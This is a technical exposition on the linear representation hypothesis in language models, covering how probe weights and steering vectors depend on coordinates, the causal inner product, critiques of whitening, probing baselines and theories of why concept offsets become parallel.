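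The distinction matters when a researcher steers a model with probe weights. Another change of coordinates turns the state (h₁, h₂) into (h₁, h₂ − h₁) and the row (u₁, u₂) into (u₁ + u₂, u₂). The example state is now (0.5, 0.5), and the row for "queen" minus the row for "king" is (2, 2). Changing the prediction from "queen" to "king" means lowering the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 2 to −2. Subtracting (0, 2) from the state does this without changing the odds of "king" against "man". Subtracting (1, 1), which lies along the readout direction, lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but it also lowers royalty, so the model predicts "man".

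*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. The only fixed rule that turns probe weights into displacements consistently under every invertible A is the one that always returns zero. Choosing an inner product allows a nonzero rule, but that rule is consistent only under rotations and reflections (and uniform rescaling, if only the direction matters). Researchers often don't choose an inner product explicitly. The paper cites work that compares probe weights with steering vectors by cosine and adds both to the hidden state.

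Training a probe can also depend on the coordinates. An unpenalized logistic regression gives the same predictions when trained on Ah as on h, but with the usual L2 penalty on the weights, the predictions can differ. With A = diag(2, 1), half the weight on royalty has the same effect, so the penalty on that weight falls to a quarter, and the retrained probe will rely more on royalty.

### Concepts as pairs of words

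Park and colleagues (2023) assign each concept two directions, one for output rows and one for hidden states, and show how to convert one into the other. They define a binary concept by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male versus female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male versus female and English versus French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

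The output-side direction of a concept W, γ̄_W, is the one that the row differences of all its pairs share. As the first section explained, it acts as a classifier on h, which Park and colleagues call measurement. The hidden-state direction, λ̄_W, comes from pairs of contexts that change the odds of W but of no separable concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They prove that

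λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z

Adding λ̄_W to h, which is called intervention, therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". In the example with the shifted coordinates, γ̄ for gender points along (2, 2) and λ̄ points along (0, 1).

Context pairs that meet this condition exactly are hard to find, so Park and colleagues compute λ̄ from γ̄ instead. This requires an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. If M is its matrix, so that the product of x and y is xᵀMy, then λ̄_W points along Mγ̄_W.

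To estimate M, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance of the output rows is a valid choice:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ y

This is the same as taking ordinary dot products after whitening the rows, which means multiplying them by Cov(u)^(−1/2) so that their variance is 1 in every direction.

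In the original toy model, the two coordinates of the rows are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the causal inner product is the ordinary one. After the change by diag(2, 1), the variances are 0.25 and 1, and the inverse covariance is diag(4, 1). The causal inner product of the new "king" and "woman" rows is 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, and their squared lengths are 10 and 2. The cosine is 2/√20 = 0.45, the same as before the change.

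This works for every invertible A, because the change in the covariance cancels the change in the rows. The causal inner product therefore gives the same result whether or not a software library has merged the normalization gains into W_U.

The restored cosine of 0.45 still isn't the true similarity of the two words. Subtracting the average row, (2, 0), from every row changes no prediction, but it turns "king" into (1, −1) and "woman" into (−1, 1), which changes their cosine to −1. Park and colleagues therefore define the inner product only for differences between rows.

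Even for differences, requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal leaves d numbers undetermined, one scale for each concept axis. Using the inverse covariance as M is one convenient way to set them. In the original toy coordinates, M = diag(4, 1) would also keep royalty and gender orthogonal, but it would raise the cosine between "queen" minus "man" and "king" minus "man" from 0.71 to 0.89.

The assumption about the vocabulary can also fail. If we add "duke" and "lord" to the toy vocabulary with the same row as "king", most royal words are male. The inverse covariance then gives royalty and gender a cosine of 0.25 instead of 0, although either concept can still change without the other.

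### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts. Twenty-two concepts came from a standard set of word analogies, four were language pairs such as French to Spanish, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words. Some tokens were ambiguous, such as the French "est", which is also a fragment of "estuary".

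For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and projected the held-out pair onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, held-out pairs aligned with the direction much more than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats". Because the projected pair was not used to estimate the direction, this is good evidence that a concept's pairs share a direction.

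Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, with larger values among verb forms and among languages. The ordinary dot product gave similar results for LLaMA-2, except that the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts.

They then used the directions as probes on randomly chosen French and Spanish Wikipedia contexts. The French-to-Spanish direction separated the two languages, but the male-to-female direction didn't. The dot product of h with an average row difference is an average logit difference, so the separation means only that in Spanish text the model gives Spanish words higher logits, relative to their French translations, than it does in French text.

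The intervention experiment used 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". Adding up to 0.4 times λ̄ for gender raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" nearly unchanged. This also follows largely from the formulas. Adding αλ̄_C to the final hidden state changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

α ⟨γ̄_C, u_queen − u_king⟩

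which is the same in every context. The experiment therefore tests the geometry of the output rows again, this time through the logits.

The formula doesn't determine whether "queen" also overtakes all the other tokens. For "Long live the", the top token changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" at α = 0.2. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token at α = 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

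### How much orthogonality comes from whitening

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that whitening makes almost any set of concepts look orthogonal. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any invented grouping of tokens would pass the orthogonality test. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, d, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Their cosines are typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2.

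A short calculation strengthens the objection. After centring and whitening, the average squared length of a row is exactly d, and the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows is also exactly d. A typical cosine is then about √d/d = 1/√d, whatever the original matrix. Centring and whitening therefore guarantee that most pairs are nearly orthogonal, so only the exceptions can provide evidence about the model.

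Golechha and colleagues ran their tests on a later method from the same group as the LLaMA-2 work. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, replace word pairs with categories such as "animal" and "mammal", and predict that certain differences between category vectors are orthogonal. With the original code on Gemma-2B, Golechha and colleagues found much the same geometry in three cases where it shouldn't have meant anything:

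- Joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.
- Five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects, behaved like real ones.
- Animal categories showed the pattern even with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

The emotion test is the weakest of these, because the theory describes whether a word has an attribute, and a word about joy may lack the attribute of sadness. The other two are more serious. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a linear direction can give 100 arbitrary tokens exactly the same score. A category's direction needs to work for words that weren't used to estimate it, as in the held-out test on LLaMA-2.

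Lee and colleagues also discuss a result from Park's group, who had shown that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the vector for "animal", but that this orthogonality disappears if a random vector r replaces the vector for "animal". However, (v_mammal − r) · r is about −|r|², which can't be near zero. Orthogonality was therefore bound to fail in the control, so the control adds little support for the result.

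The objection undermines the argument from orthogonality, but it doesn't explain the held-out alignment of word pairs in LLaMA-2, since unrelated pairs would have had projections near zero. Some of the exceptions to orthogonality may also result from arithmetic, because the verb concepts reuse words. For example, "accept" is in both "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted". If the whitened vectors a, b and c for three sets of tokens are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between b − a and c − a is 0.5, whatever the words mean.

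Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can make directions nearly orthogonal, and study the exceptions. They computed directions for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages, plus three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly orthogonal, and the larger overlaps tended to follow linguistic relationships. For example, directions involving German overlapped with the capitalization direction, which fits the German practice of capitalizing nouns.

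The German result is hard to attribute to whitening, but that isn't true of all the overlaps. Of the 378 possible comparisons between two language pairs, 168 have a language in common, and if the pairs reuse that language's words, they will overlap for the arithmetic reason above. Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages form a shape like a tetrahedron, but almost any four points do. Repeating the analysis with shuffled translations, so that each word keeps its language but is no longer paired with its translation, would help show how much the results depend on real translation pairs.

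### Which coordinates a model's architecture fixes

Yao and colleagues respond to such disputes by asking which changes of coordinates should leave a claim true. At a minimum, the claim should hold under every change that the architecture allows without altering the function the model computes. A property that differs between two settings of the weights that compute the same function is a property of the weights, not the function. They apply this to attention, where one can transform a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose without changing any attention score. (Rotary position encoding, used in many models, allows fewer such changes but still enough to alter cosines.) One method for saving memory discards stored keys with high cosine similarity to other keys, so it could discard different tokens under two settings of the weights that produce identical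 outputs.

The same test shows when cosines between rows of W_U are well defined. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, one can apply A = diag(2, 1) by doubling one gain of the output normalization and halving the matching column of W_U, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

Tying the tables rules this out. Token v's vector e_v is now both an input state and an output row. As an input state it has to become Ae_v, and as an output row it has to become A⁻ᵀe_v. The model has only one table, so

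Ae_v = A⁻ᵀe_v for every token v

Multiplying both sides by Aᵀ gives AᵀAe_v = e_v. The vocabulary's vectors normally span all d dimensions, so AᵀA = I. A is therefore orthogonal, a rotation or a reflection, and preserves every length and angle. In the toy model, diag(2, 1) would require "king" to be (6, −1) as an input and (1.5, −1) as an output row.

The same A has to apply at both ends because the residual stream adds each layer's output to the input row.

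Even in untied models, output normalization limits which linear changes of coordinates in the residual stream leave the model's output the same. RMSNorm divides each state by its size, and stretching one coordinate would change the sizes of different states by different factors. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling change all sizes by the same factor, and the normalization cancels the rescaling. With standard layer normalization, the change must also preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1), because the model subtracts the mean. An untied model can still split scaling between the gains and W_U in different ways, so cosines between rows are well defined once the gains have been merged into W_U.

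In a tied model, unequal gains also rule out most rotations, because a rotation would mix coordinates that the gains scale differently. If all the gains differ, the only transformations left are reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs and rescaling them all by the same factor.

Even well-defined cosines may not carry meaning. Gemma-2B is a tied model, so its ordinary cosines are well defined, but Park and colleagues found that they didn't reflect the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product did. They suggest that the origin matters in a tied table. That can't be the direct cause, because the origin cancels in the row differences they compared. A few directions with large variance, perhaps ones that serve the input embedding, could have the same effect.

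Yao and colleagues add that the geometry found in one trained model is established only for that training run. Generalizing from it requires showing that it is stable across random seeds.

### Comparing the probe with the model's answer

A better comparison uses the scores that the probe and the readout direction give to actual texts, because scores don't depend on the coordinates. Suppose a probe predicts whether a statement is true, and each prompt ends by asking the model to answer " True" or " False". The baseline is the logit difference

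s = (u_True − u_False) · h

With a threshold of zero, this selects whichever of the two tokens the model gives the higher logit. The model may be biased towards one answer in general, so fitting the threshold on the probe's training data makes the comparison fairer. The choice of tokens also matters, since " True", "True" and " true" usually have separate rows in the unembedding matrix.

Next, compute the correlation between the probe's scores and s on held-out texts. If r is the readout direction and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, this correlation is

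wᵀΣr / √(wᵀΣw · rᵀΣr)

The correlation between the probe's scores and the scores from r is a cosine whose inner product is defined by the covariance of the hidden states. It stays the same when h becomes Ah and both directions are transformed to match. It can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. Suppose r = (0, 2, 0), the coordinates of h are uncorrelated, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. A probe with weights (0, 2, 10) has an ordinary cosine of only 0.20 with r, but if the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the scores correlate at above 0.99. A probe with weights (0, 2, 0.5) has an ordinary cosine of 0.97 with r, but if the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is only 0.20.

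Statements that the model gets wrong are the most informative. Imagine two probes tested on 1,000 statements, of which the model answers 900 correctly:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the model is right (900) | 890 | 830 |
| Correct where the model is wrong (100) | 20 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement with the model's answer | 97% | 85% |

Probe A has mostly recovered the model's answer. Its accuracy is 91 percent, one point above the model's, and it repeats 80 of the model's 100 errors. Probe B has the same accuracy but detects something that the answer doesn't express. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference.

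In He and colleagues' word-sense test, described in the previous section, the probe on the whole hidden state did only slightly better than the feature contributions to one word's logit. So most of what the probe found was available along directions that raise or lower that logit. But there were many such features, so the result doesn't show that a single logit difference would have done as well.

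### Removing the answer direction

One can also remove the readout direction and train a new probe on what is left. There are two ways to do this:

h − r (r · h) / (r · r)

h − Σr (r · (h − μ)) / (rᵀΣr)

where μ is the average hidden state. Both give every text the same logit difference between " True" and " False", so the new probe can't read it directly. The first formula makes the smallest possible change to each state in the current coordinates. The second also removes everything that correlates linearly with the logit difference, and its effect doesn't depend on the coordinates.

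For example, suppose royalty and gender both have variance 1 in a set of texts and a correlation of 0.9, and we want to remove gender. The first formula leaves royalty unchanged, so a probe can still predict gender from it quite well. The second formula adjusts royalty by subtracting 0.9 times gender's deviation from its mean, which leaves no linear relation between the two.

If the new probe succeeds after the first removal but falls to chance after the second, the rest of the state probably only duplicated the answer. If it still succeeds after the second, the state contains linear information about the label that isn't in the logit difference. This information may still represent the answer through other tokens, such as " Yes" or " correct", so one should remove those tokens' readout directions too.

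However, removing every difference between unembedding rows would leave almost nothing to probe, because these differences span the entire hidden space apart from any directions that have little or no effect on the output. Researchers therefore have to specify which tokens count as the answer.

### Control tasks, topics and layers

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much a probe can learn by memorizing. A control task assigns each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The hidden state can't encode these labels in any meaningful way, so high accuracy shows only that the probe can recognize individual words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

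For statements about cities, the equivalent is to give each city a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same cities. If the probe reaches 90 percent accuracy on the random labels and 93 percent on truth, the 93 percent is weak evidence that the hidden state represents truth.

Holding out whole topics tests for a different shortcut. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities may fail on chemistry because it relied on wording or famous names. The logit difference has only a threshold to fit, so its accuracy indicates how hard the new topic is for the model. If the probe's accuracy drops from 95 to 70 percent while the logit difference stays near 90, the probe probably depended on the topic. If both fall to 70, the model may have learned less chemistry.

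These are the main outcomes for a probe on the final hidden state:

| Result on held-out texts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than the logit difference and repeats the model's errors | It has recovered the model's answer |
| The logit difference does clearly better | The probe had too little data or overfitted |
| The probe does better, including on the model's errors, and survives the second removal | The state contains information that the answer doesn't express |
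| The probe also predicts random labels for each subject | It can memorize subjects |
| The probe fails on new topics and the logit difference doesn't | It relied on features of the training topics |

A researcher can compare layers by training a separate probe at each one and using a lens to calculate the logit difference there. If the probe becomes accurate at layer 15 but the lens difference only becomes accurate at layer 28, the hidden state may contain the property well before the model forms its answer. For early layers, a fitted lens is a fairer baseline than an unfitted one.

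Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the final hidden state, as Lee and colleagues stress, so they can't justify treating a probe direction in the middle of a model as a concept direction. Lee and colleagues report that linear probing and steering for sentiment and detoxification worked best in middle layers and became less effective towards the final layer. The performance of probes for time and place levelled off about halfway through the layers. A final-layer probe may therefore miss a property the model used earlier.

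The choice of label can matter even more than the choice of layer. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers instead labeled pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth layer.

### Testing by intervention

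As the first section explained, the effect of editing the final hidden state follows directly from the rows of W_U, so a useful intervention has to take place at an earlier layer. One has to convert probe weights w into a displacement before adding them to a hidden state, because weights and displacements transform differently when the coordinates change. Multiplying w by the covariance of the hidden states, Σ, gives a vector Σw that transforms as a displacement does. The difference between the average hidden states of the two classes also transforms this way, and computing it doesn't require a probe.

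These displacements describe how states usually differ when the property differs, so they include anything that tends to accompany the property. If most true statements in the data are also short, the edit may change length as well as truth. Park and colleagues' λ̄ is meant to change one concept and leave the separable ones alone, but it relies on the output rows, so it isn't guaranteed to work at earlier layers.

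*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* also avoids word pairs, partly because they can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Its method takes the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts, divides each difference by its length, and averages the results. In the whitened version, that length is proportional to the spread, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes the difference would cause. The paper also cites a truthfulness experiment in which steering with probe weights worked significantly worse than steering with such differences, as one would expect if probe weights and hidden-state differences are different kinds of object.

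A useful intervention test compares the chosen displacement with random ones of the same size, and also checks whether unrelated answers change. If the target answer changes and the unrelated answers don't, the model probably uses the property at that layer. If nothing changes, the model may not use it, or the displacement may be wrong even though the probe is accurate.

Changing the log-odds also doesn't guarantee a change in the model's text. Marinov and colleagues added their language directions to hidden states and found that the log-odds between translations usually moved as expected. But the edits gave little reliable control over the generated language, and the results depended heavily on context and on how the tokenizer divided the words.

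## What theory predicts about linear structure, and why it is only approximate

In LLaMA-2, the vector offsets between word pairs that express the same concept point in roughly the same direction. The training loss has no term for these offsets, so a theory has to explain both why shared directions appear and why they are only approximate.

### What parallel offsets mean for predictions

In the four-word model, "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man", so the log-odds of the two pairs are equal in every context. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that two offsets are parallel exactly when one pair's log-odds are a fixed multiple β of the other's in every context. If β is 2, a context that makes "woman" 3 times as likely as "man" must make "queen" 9 times as likely as "king". The offsets need to be parallel only in the directions that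 affect predictions.

Parallel offsets therefore imply a pattern in text that does not always hold. After "To beat his queen of hearts, she played the", a good model might make "king" 20 times as likely as "queen", but nothing in that context justifies making "man" 20 times as likely as "woman".

The toy model can't separate the two. A gender coordinate of −1.5 gives the right odds for the cards but also makes "man" 20 times as likely as "woman". With a royalty coordinate of 3, "man" is only 1/400 as likely as "king", so this mistake adds very little to the loss, and training does little to correct it in this context.

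A larger model could avoid the mistake by adding a third coordinate for card rank, with 1 for "king", −1 for "queen" and 0 for the other two words. The offsets are then (0, 2, −2) and (0, 2, 0), and their cosine is 0.71. If the hidden state's third coordinate is zero outside card games, the log-odds of the two pairs still match in those contexts. So a model that has learned gender can still have a cosine below 1 because it has also learned a second use of a word.

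### Offsets from co-occurrence counts

The oldest explanation concerns word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the years before transformers that give each word one vector based on the words that occur near it. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text. PMI is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with connecting word2vec to a factorization of the PMI matrix, in which the dot product of two word vectors approximates the words' PMI.

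If the dot products matched PMI exactly, then for any word j

(w_queen − w_king) · w_j = log [P(j | queen) / P(j | king)]

The offset between "king" and "queen" therefore matches the offset between "man" and "woman" if these ratios match for every word j. For example, "she" must be more common near "queen" than near "king" by the same factor as near "woman" compared with "man". "Throne" must be equally common near "queen" and "king", as it presumably is near "woman" and "man". This is the log-odds condition again, with neighbouring words in place of whole contexts.

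Researchers have justified the condition in different ways. Arora and colleagues (2016) modelled text as a random walk through a space of meanings that is the same in all directions. In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Allen and Hospedales proved that when word vectors factor PMI, the sum of several words' vectors matches another word's vector to the extent that the word paraphrases them. They also derived explicit error terms for any mismatch.

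Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to the random-walk account because its symmetry implies a PMI matrix with many identical eigenvalues, while the eigenvalues of real PMI matrices are widely spread. In their own model, each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, agreeing on attribute k multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1 + s_k, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − s_k. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

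PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ_k γ_k α_(i,k) α_(j,k), where γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)]

and α_(i,k) is 1 if word i has attribute k and −1 if it doesn't. Factoring this matrix gives word i a coordinate √γ_k α_(i,k) for each attribute, plus at most one coordinate that is the same for every word.

Suppose s is 0.8 for royalty and 0.4 for gender. Then γ is 1.10 for royalty and 0.42 for gender, so "queen" gets the vector (1.05, 0.65), "king" gets (1.05, −0.65), "woman" gets (−1.05, 0.65) and "man" gets (−1.05, −0.65). The offset from "king" to "queen" exactly equals the offset from "man" to "woman", whatever the values of s.

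The logarithm is essential because without it the matrix also contains products of attributes, such as royalty times gender, and the match fails once the vectors have enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from Wikipedia counts also completed analogies better with the logarithm.

The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a pair. The gender offset comes mostly from how "king" and "queen" each co-occur with thousands of other words. With d = 12, the model has 4,096 words. Setting the PMI to zero for all pairs that differ only in gender changes the matrix by an amount of order 64, while its important eigenvalues are of order 4,096.

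Real training doesn't factor PMI exactly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use an earlier result that word2vec approximately factors a related matrix with entries

2(R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = P(i, j)/(P(i) P(j))

For R = 3 this gives 1.00, close to log 3 = 1.10, but for R = 10 it gives 1.64 instead of log 10 = 2.30. The sum over attributes is therefore less accurate for strongly associated words.

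These proofs cover word vectors trained on pair counts. A transformer multiplies W_U by a hidden state that depends on the whole preceding text, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. The closest case is the layerless model from the first section, which can only learn how often one token follows another. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn such pair statistics before more complex ones. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that some of the geometry carries over to transformers.

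Word2vec also trains two tables, one for words and one for their neighbours. They allow the same changes of coordinates as h and W_U. Any such change would keep parallel offsets parallel but can alter lengths and angles. Karkada and colleagues assume a special starting point for training to determine the geometry.

### Softmax training and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that a set of binary concepts determines the next token, and that each combination of concepts corresponds to a different token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open.

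The first result of Jiang and colleagues assumes that the model gives the same log-odds of male against female in every context that leaves gender open, for both royal and common words. All gender offsets are then parallel within the space that the hidden states of those contexts span. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned their probabilities. But in real text some roles are male more often than others, and Jiang and colleagues say that requiring the log-odds to match under every condition is too strict for language.

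Their main result concerns contexts that do settle gender. If a context rules out male words, their correct probability is zero, so training keeps increasing the logit differences. Let h₁ be the hidden state of a context that requires a female word, h₀ that of a context that requires a male word, and Δ the offset for one pair. They isolate this part of the loss for each pair:

exp(−Δ · h₁) + exp(Δ · h₀)

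This is a classification problem with two data points. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to turn Δ towards the direction that separates the points with the widest margin. That direction depends only on h₁ and h₀, so it is the same for every pair.

In the toy model, let h₁ = (0.5, 1) and h₀ = (0.5, −1), and suppose the offsets start at (1, 0.2) for the royal pair and (−0.5, 0.3) for the common pair, with a cosine of −0.74. With very small training steps, the first coordinate of each offset shrinks and the second grows. When the second coordinates reach 5, the offsets are about (0.31, 5) and (−0.16, 5), and their cosine is above 0.99. Growth then slows so sharply that reaching 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

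This argument keeps the hidden states fixed. If gradient descent also trains them, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the offsets end up parallel to h₁ − h₀ as well. This is a stronger prediction, because the output layer alone allows changes of coordinates that would make readout directions and displacements differ. Gradient descent can lead to a particular choice of coordinates because its updates depend on the coordinates used.

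Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three to seven concepts, many of them dependent on each other. Average cosines ranged from 0.972 to 0.997 between offsets of the same concept and from 0.973 to 0.990 between offsets and hidden-state differences. Linear structure also appeared when training used Adam, a different algorithm, and when the data left out some contexts or some combinations of concepts.

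A test in LLaMA-2 compared the average difference between hidden states for 150 translated passages per language pair with the offsets of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference matched the related word concepts best, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The suggested explanation is that natural language is more complex than the simulations and that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

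The theory also predicts that a hidden-state change for one concept is orthogonal to the offsets of another if the two concepts are unrelated. In the simulations, however, offsets of different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on each other. Orthogonality therefore doesn't show that a model treats two concepts as independent.

The gradient-descent theorems cover a simplified loss with only two contexts, not the full training of a language model. The assumption of one token for each combination of concepts is also unrealistic. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can cover every combination of at most 14 binary concepts, and a word such as "king" would need several combinations. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, the proofs apply only to the final hidden state.

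### What identical predictions imply

The gradient-descent explanation depends on how a model was trained. Marconato and colleagues instead ask what two models must have in common if their next-token probabilities match in every context.

Roeder and colleagues (2021) answered this earlier for two models with the same d, provided that one model's hidden states span all d dimensions and its row differences do too. The models then differ only by an invertible change of coordinates like those in the previous section, which keeps parallel offsets parallel.

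Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements. In each model, they identify the part of the hidden states and the part of the row differences that contribute to their dot products. They prove that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates these parts, even if the models have different values of d. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

We can see why this exception matters by adding a third coordinate to the toy model that is zero in every hidden state. Its value in the output rows has no effect on the predictions, so we can set it to 10 for "queen" and 0 for the other words. The offsets then become (0, 2, 10) and (0, 2, 0), and their cosine falls to 0.20. They are still parallel in the first two coordinates, the only ones that affect the predictions.

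Their all-or-none theorem concerns questions that one can append to a text. Let s be a text and q a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents q linearly if

h(s + q) = A_q h(s) + a_q

for every text s, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The matrix A_q and the vector a_q must be the same for all texts. A linear probe on h(s) can then reproduce the answer probabilities the model would give if it saw the question. The probe's weights for "yes" are A_qᵀ u_yes, and its intercept is a_q · u_yes.

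If all the directions involved affect predictions, models that make the same predictions either all have this property or all lack it. Whether such a probe can work perfectly therefore depends on the model's probabilities, not its particular weights. But the probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover information that has no effect on the next token, such as the quotation-mark coordinate. Another model could make the same predictions and store that information differently, or not at all.

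The theorem does not explain why a linear property exists. It applies equally to offsets between random strings. It also requires exactly equal predictions and a shared vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues expect it could extend to the tokens two vocabularies have in common.

They also point out that principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance, often shows parallel offsets in trained models. This is puzzling because large differences in directions that don't affect predictions would hide the pattern. Those differences are therefore probably small, either because the models meet Roeder and colleagues' conditions or because something in training keeps the unused parts small. Weight decay could plausibly do this.

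### Reasons for approximate linearity

The most direct reason that linear structure is only approximate is that the log-odds of two pairs do not move together in every context. The expected error can be stated exactly because, across a set of contexts, the correlation between the two pairs' log-odds equals the cosine between their offsets under the hidden-state covariance. The previous section used the same inner product to compare probe scores.

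The correlation between two pairs' log-odds can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine between their offsets. Suppose 1 percent of contexts are about card games, the card coordinate is 1.5 in those contexts and zero elsewhere, and the gender coordinate has variance 1 and is unrelated to it. The log-odds of the two pairs then have a correlation of 0.99, even though the ordinary cosine between their offsets is 0.71. Jiang and colleagues measured ordinary cosines in LLaMA-2 and found that offsets of the same concept were somewhat aligned, but far from perfectly. Those cosines don't show how closely the log-odds agree, which can be measured using only the two pairs' log-odds in a few thousand contexts.

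A model may also have too few dimensions to represent every relation. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the vectors capture attributes from strongest to weakest. With one dimension, the toy words' vectors would capture only royalty, so "king" and "queen" would have identical vectors. Weak relations should therefore appear only once the vectors have enough dimensions. On Wikipedia text, analogy accuracy did rise with the number of dimensions, at different rates for different kinds of analogy, and then levelled off.

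Extra dimensions can also hurt, because they start to capture noise. With 2^d words and random errors of standard deviation σ in the PMI values, the model predicts that this begins at around 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, or about 16 for 256 words and σ = 1. Simulations showed the expected decline.

The effect of a shortage of dimensions on W_U is less clear. The softmax bottleneck forces a model to get some log-odds wrong, and sharing one gender direction across hundreds of word pairs takes fewer dimensions than giving each pair its own. A small d could therefore make offsets more parallel than the text justifies. Jiang and colleagues still found reasonably linear concepts when they reduced the number of dimensions in their simulations, but this result doesn't show whether the reduction made the concepts more linear.

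Rare tokens have noisier statistics. If two words occur together n times, the random error in the logarithm of the count is roughly 1/√n, or 0.5 for four occurrences. This is large compared with the toy PMI model, where "queen" and "king" differ by only 0.85 in their PMI with any given word. A word's vector averages over many neighbours, which reduces the error. The logarithm is undefined for pairs that never occur together, so Korchinski and colleagues add 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm.

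Some evidence from language models suggests that frequency matters. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a linear form in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often occur together, such as country to capital, but found no linear form for rarer ones, such as company to chief executive. This agrees with the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because companies change chief executives more often than countries change capitals.

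A word with several senses has one row in each table, so its statistics mix those of all its senses. Suppose that "trick" is 50 times as common as chance near the card sense of "king" or "queen" and half as common as chance near the royal sense. If 20 percent of uses of "king" and 10 percent of uses of "queen" refer to cards, the overall ratios to chance are 10.4 and 5.45. Their logarithms differ by 0.65, while those for "man" and "woman" may not differ at all with the same neighbour. The error is largest for neighbours that, like "trick", belong to the second sense.

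Korchinski and colleagues leave words with several senses out of their model. Karkada and colleagues found that the other meaning of "May" displaced it from the other months in their Wikipedia vectors, so they excluded it when computing the principal components. They don't measure how much of the overall error comes from words with multiple senses.

Interference arises when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions can't all be orthogonal. If the directions in a d-dimensional space were random and k other concepts were active with equal strength, reading one concept would pick up an error of about √(k/d) times that strength. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the error is about 0.16 times that strength. Jiang and colleagues' simulations with fewer dimensions measured how linear the concepts were, not how much one concept disturbs the reading of another.

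Interference also doesn't necessarily make offsets less parallel. If the gender direction overlaps with the royalty direction by the same amount in every pair, all gender offsets still point the same way. The overlap mainly affects probes, which pick up royalty along with gender, and interventions, which change both.

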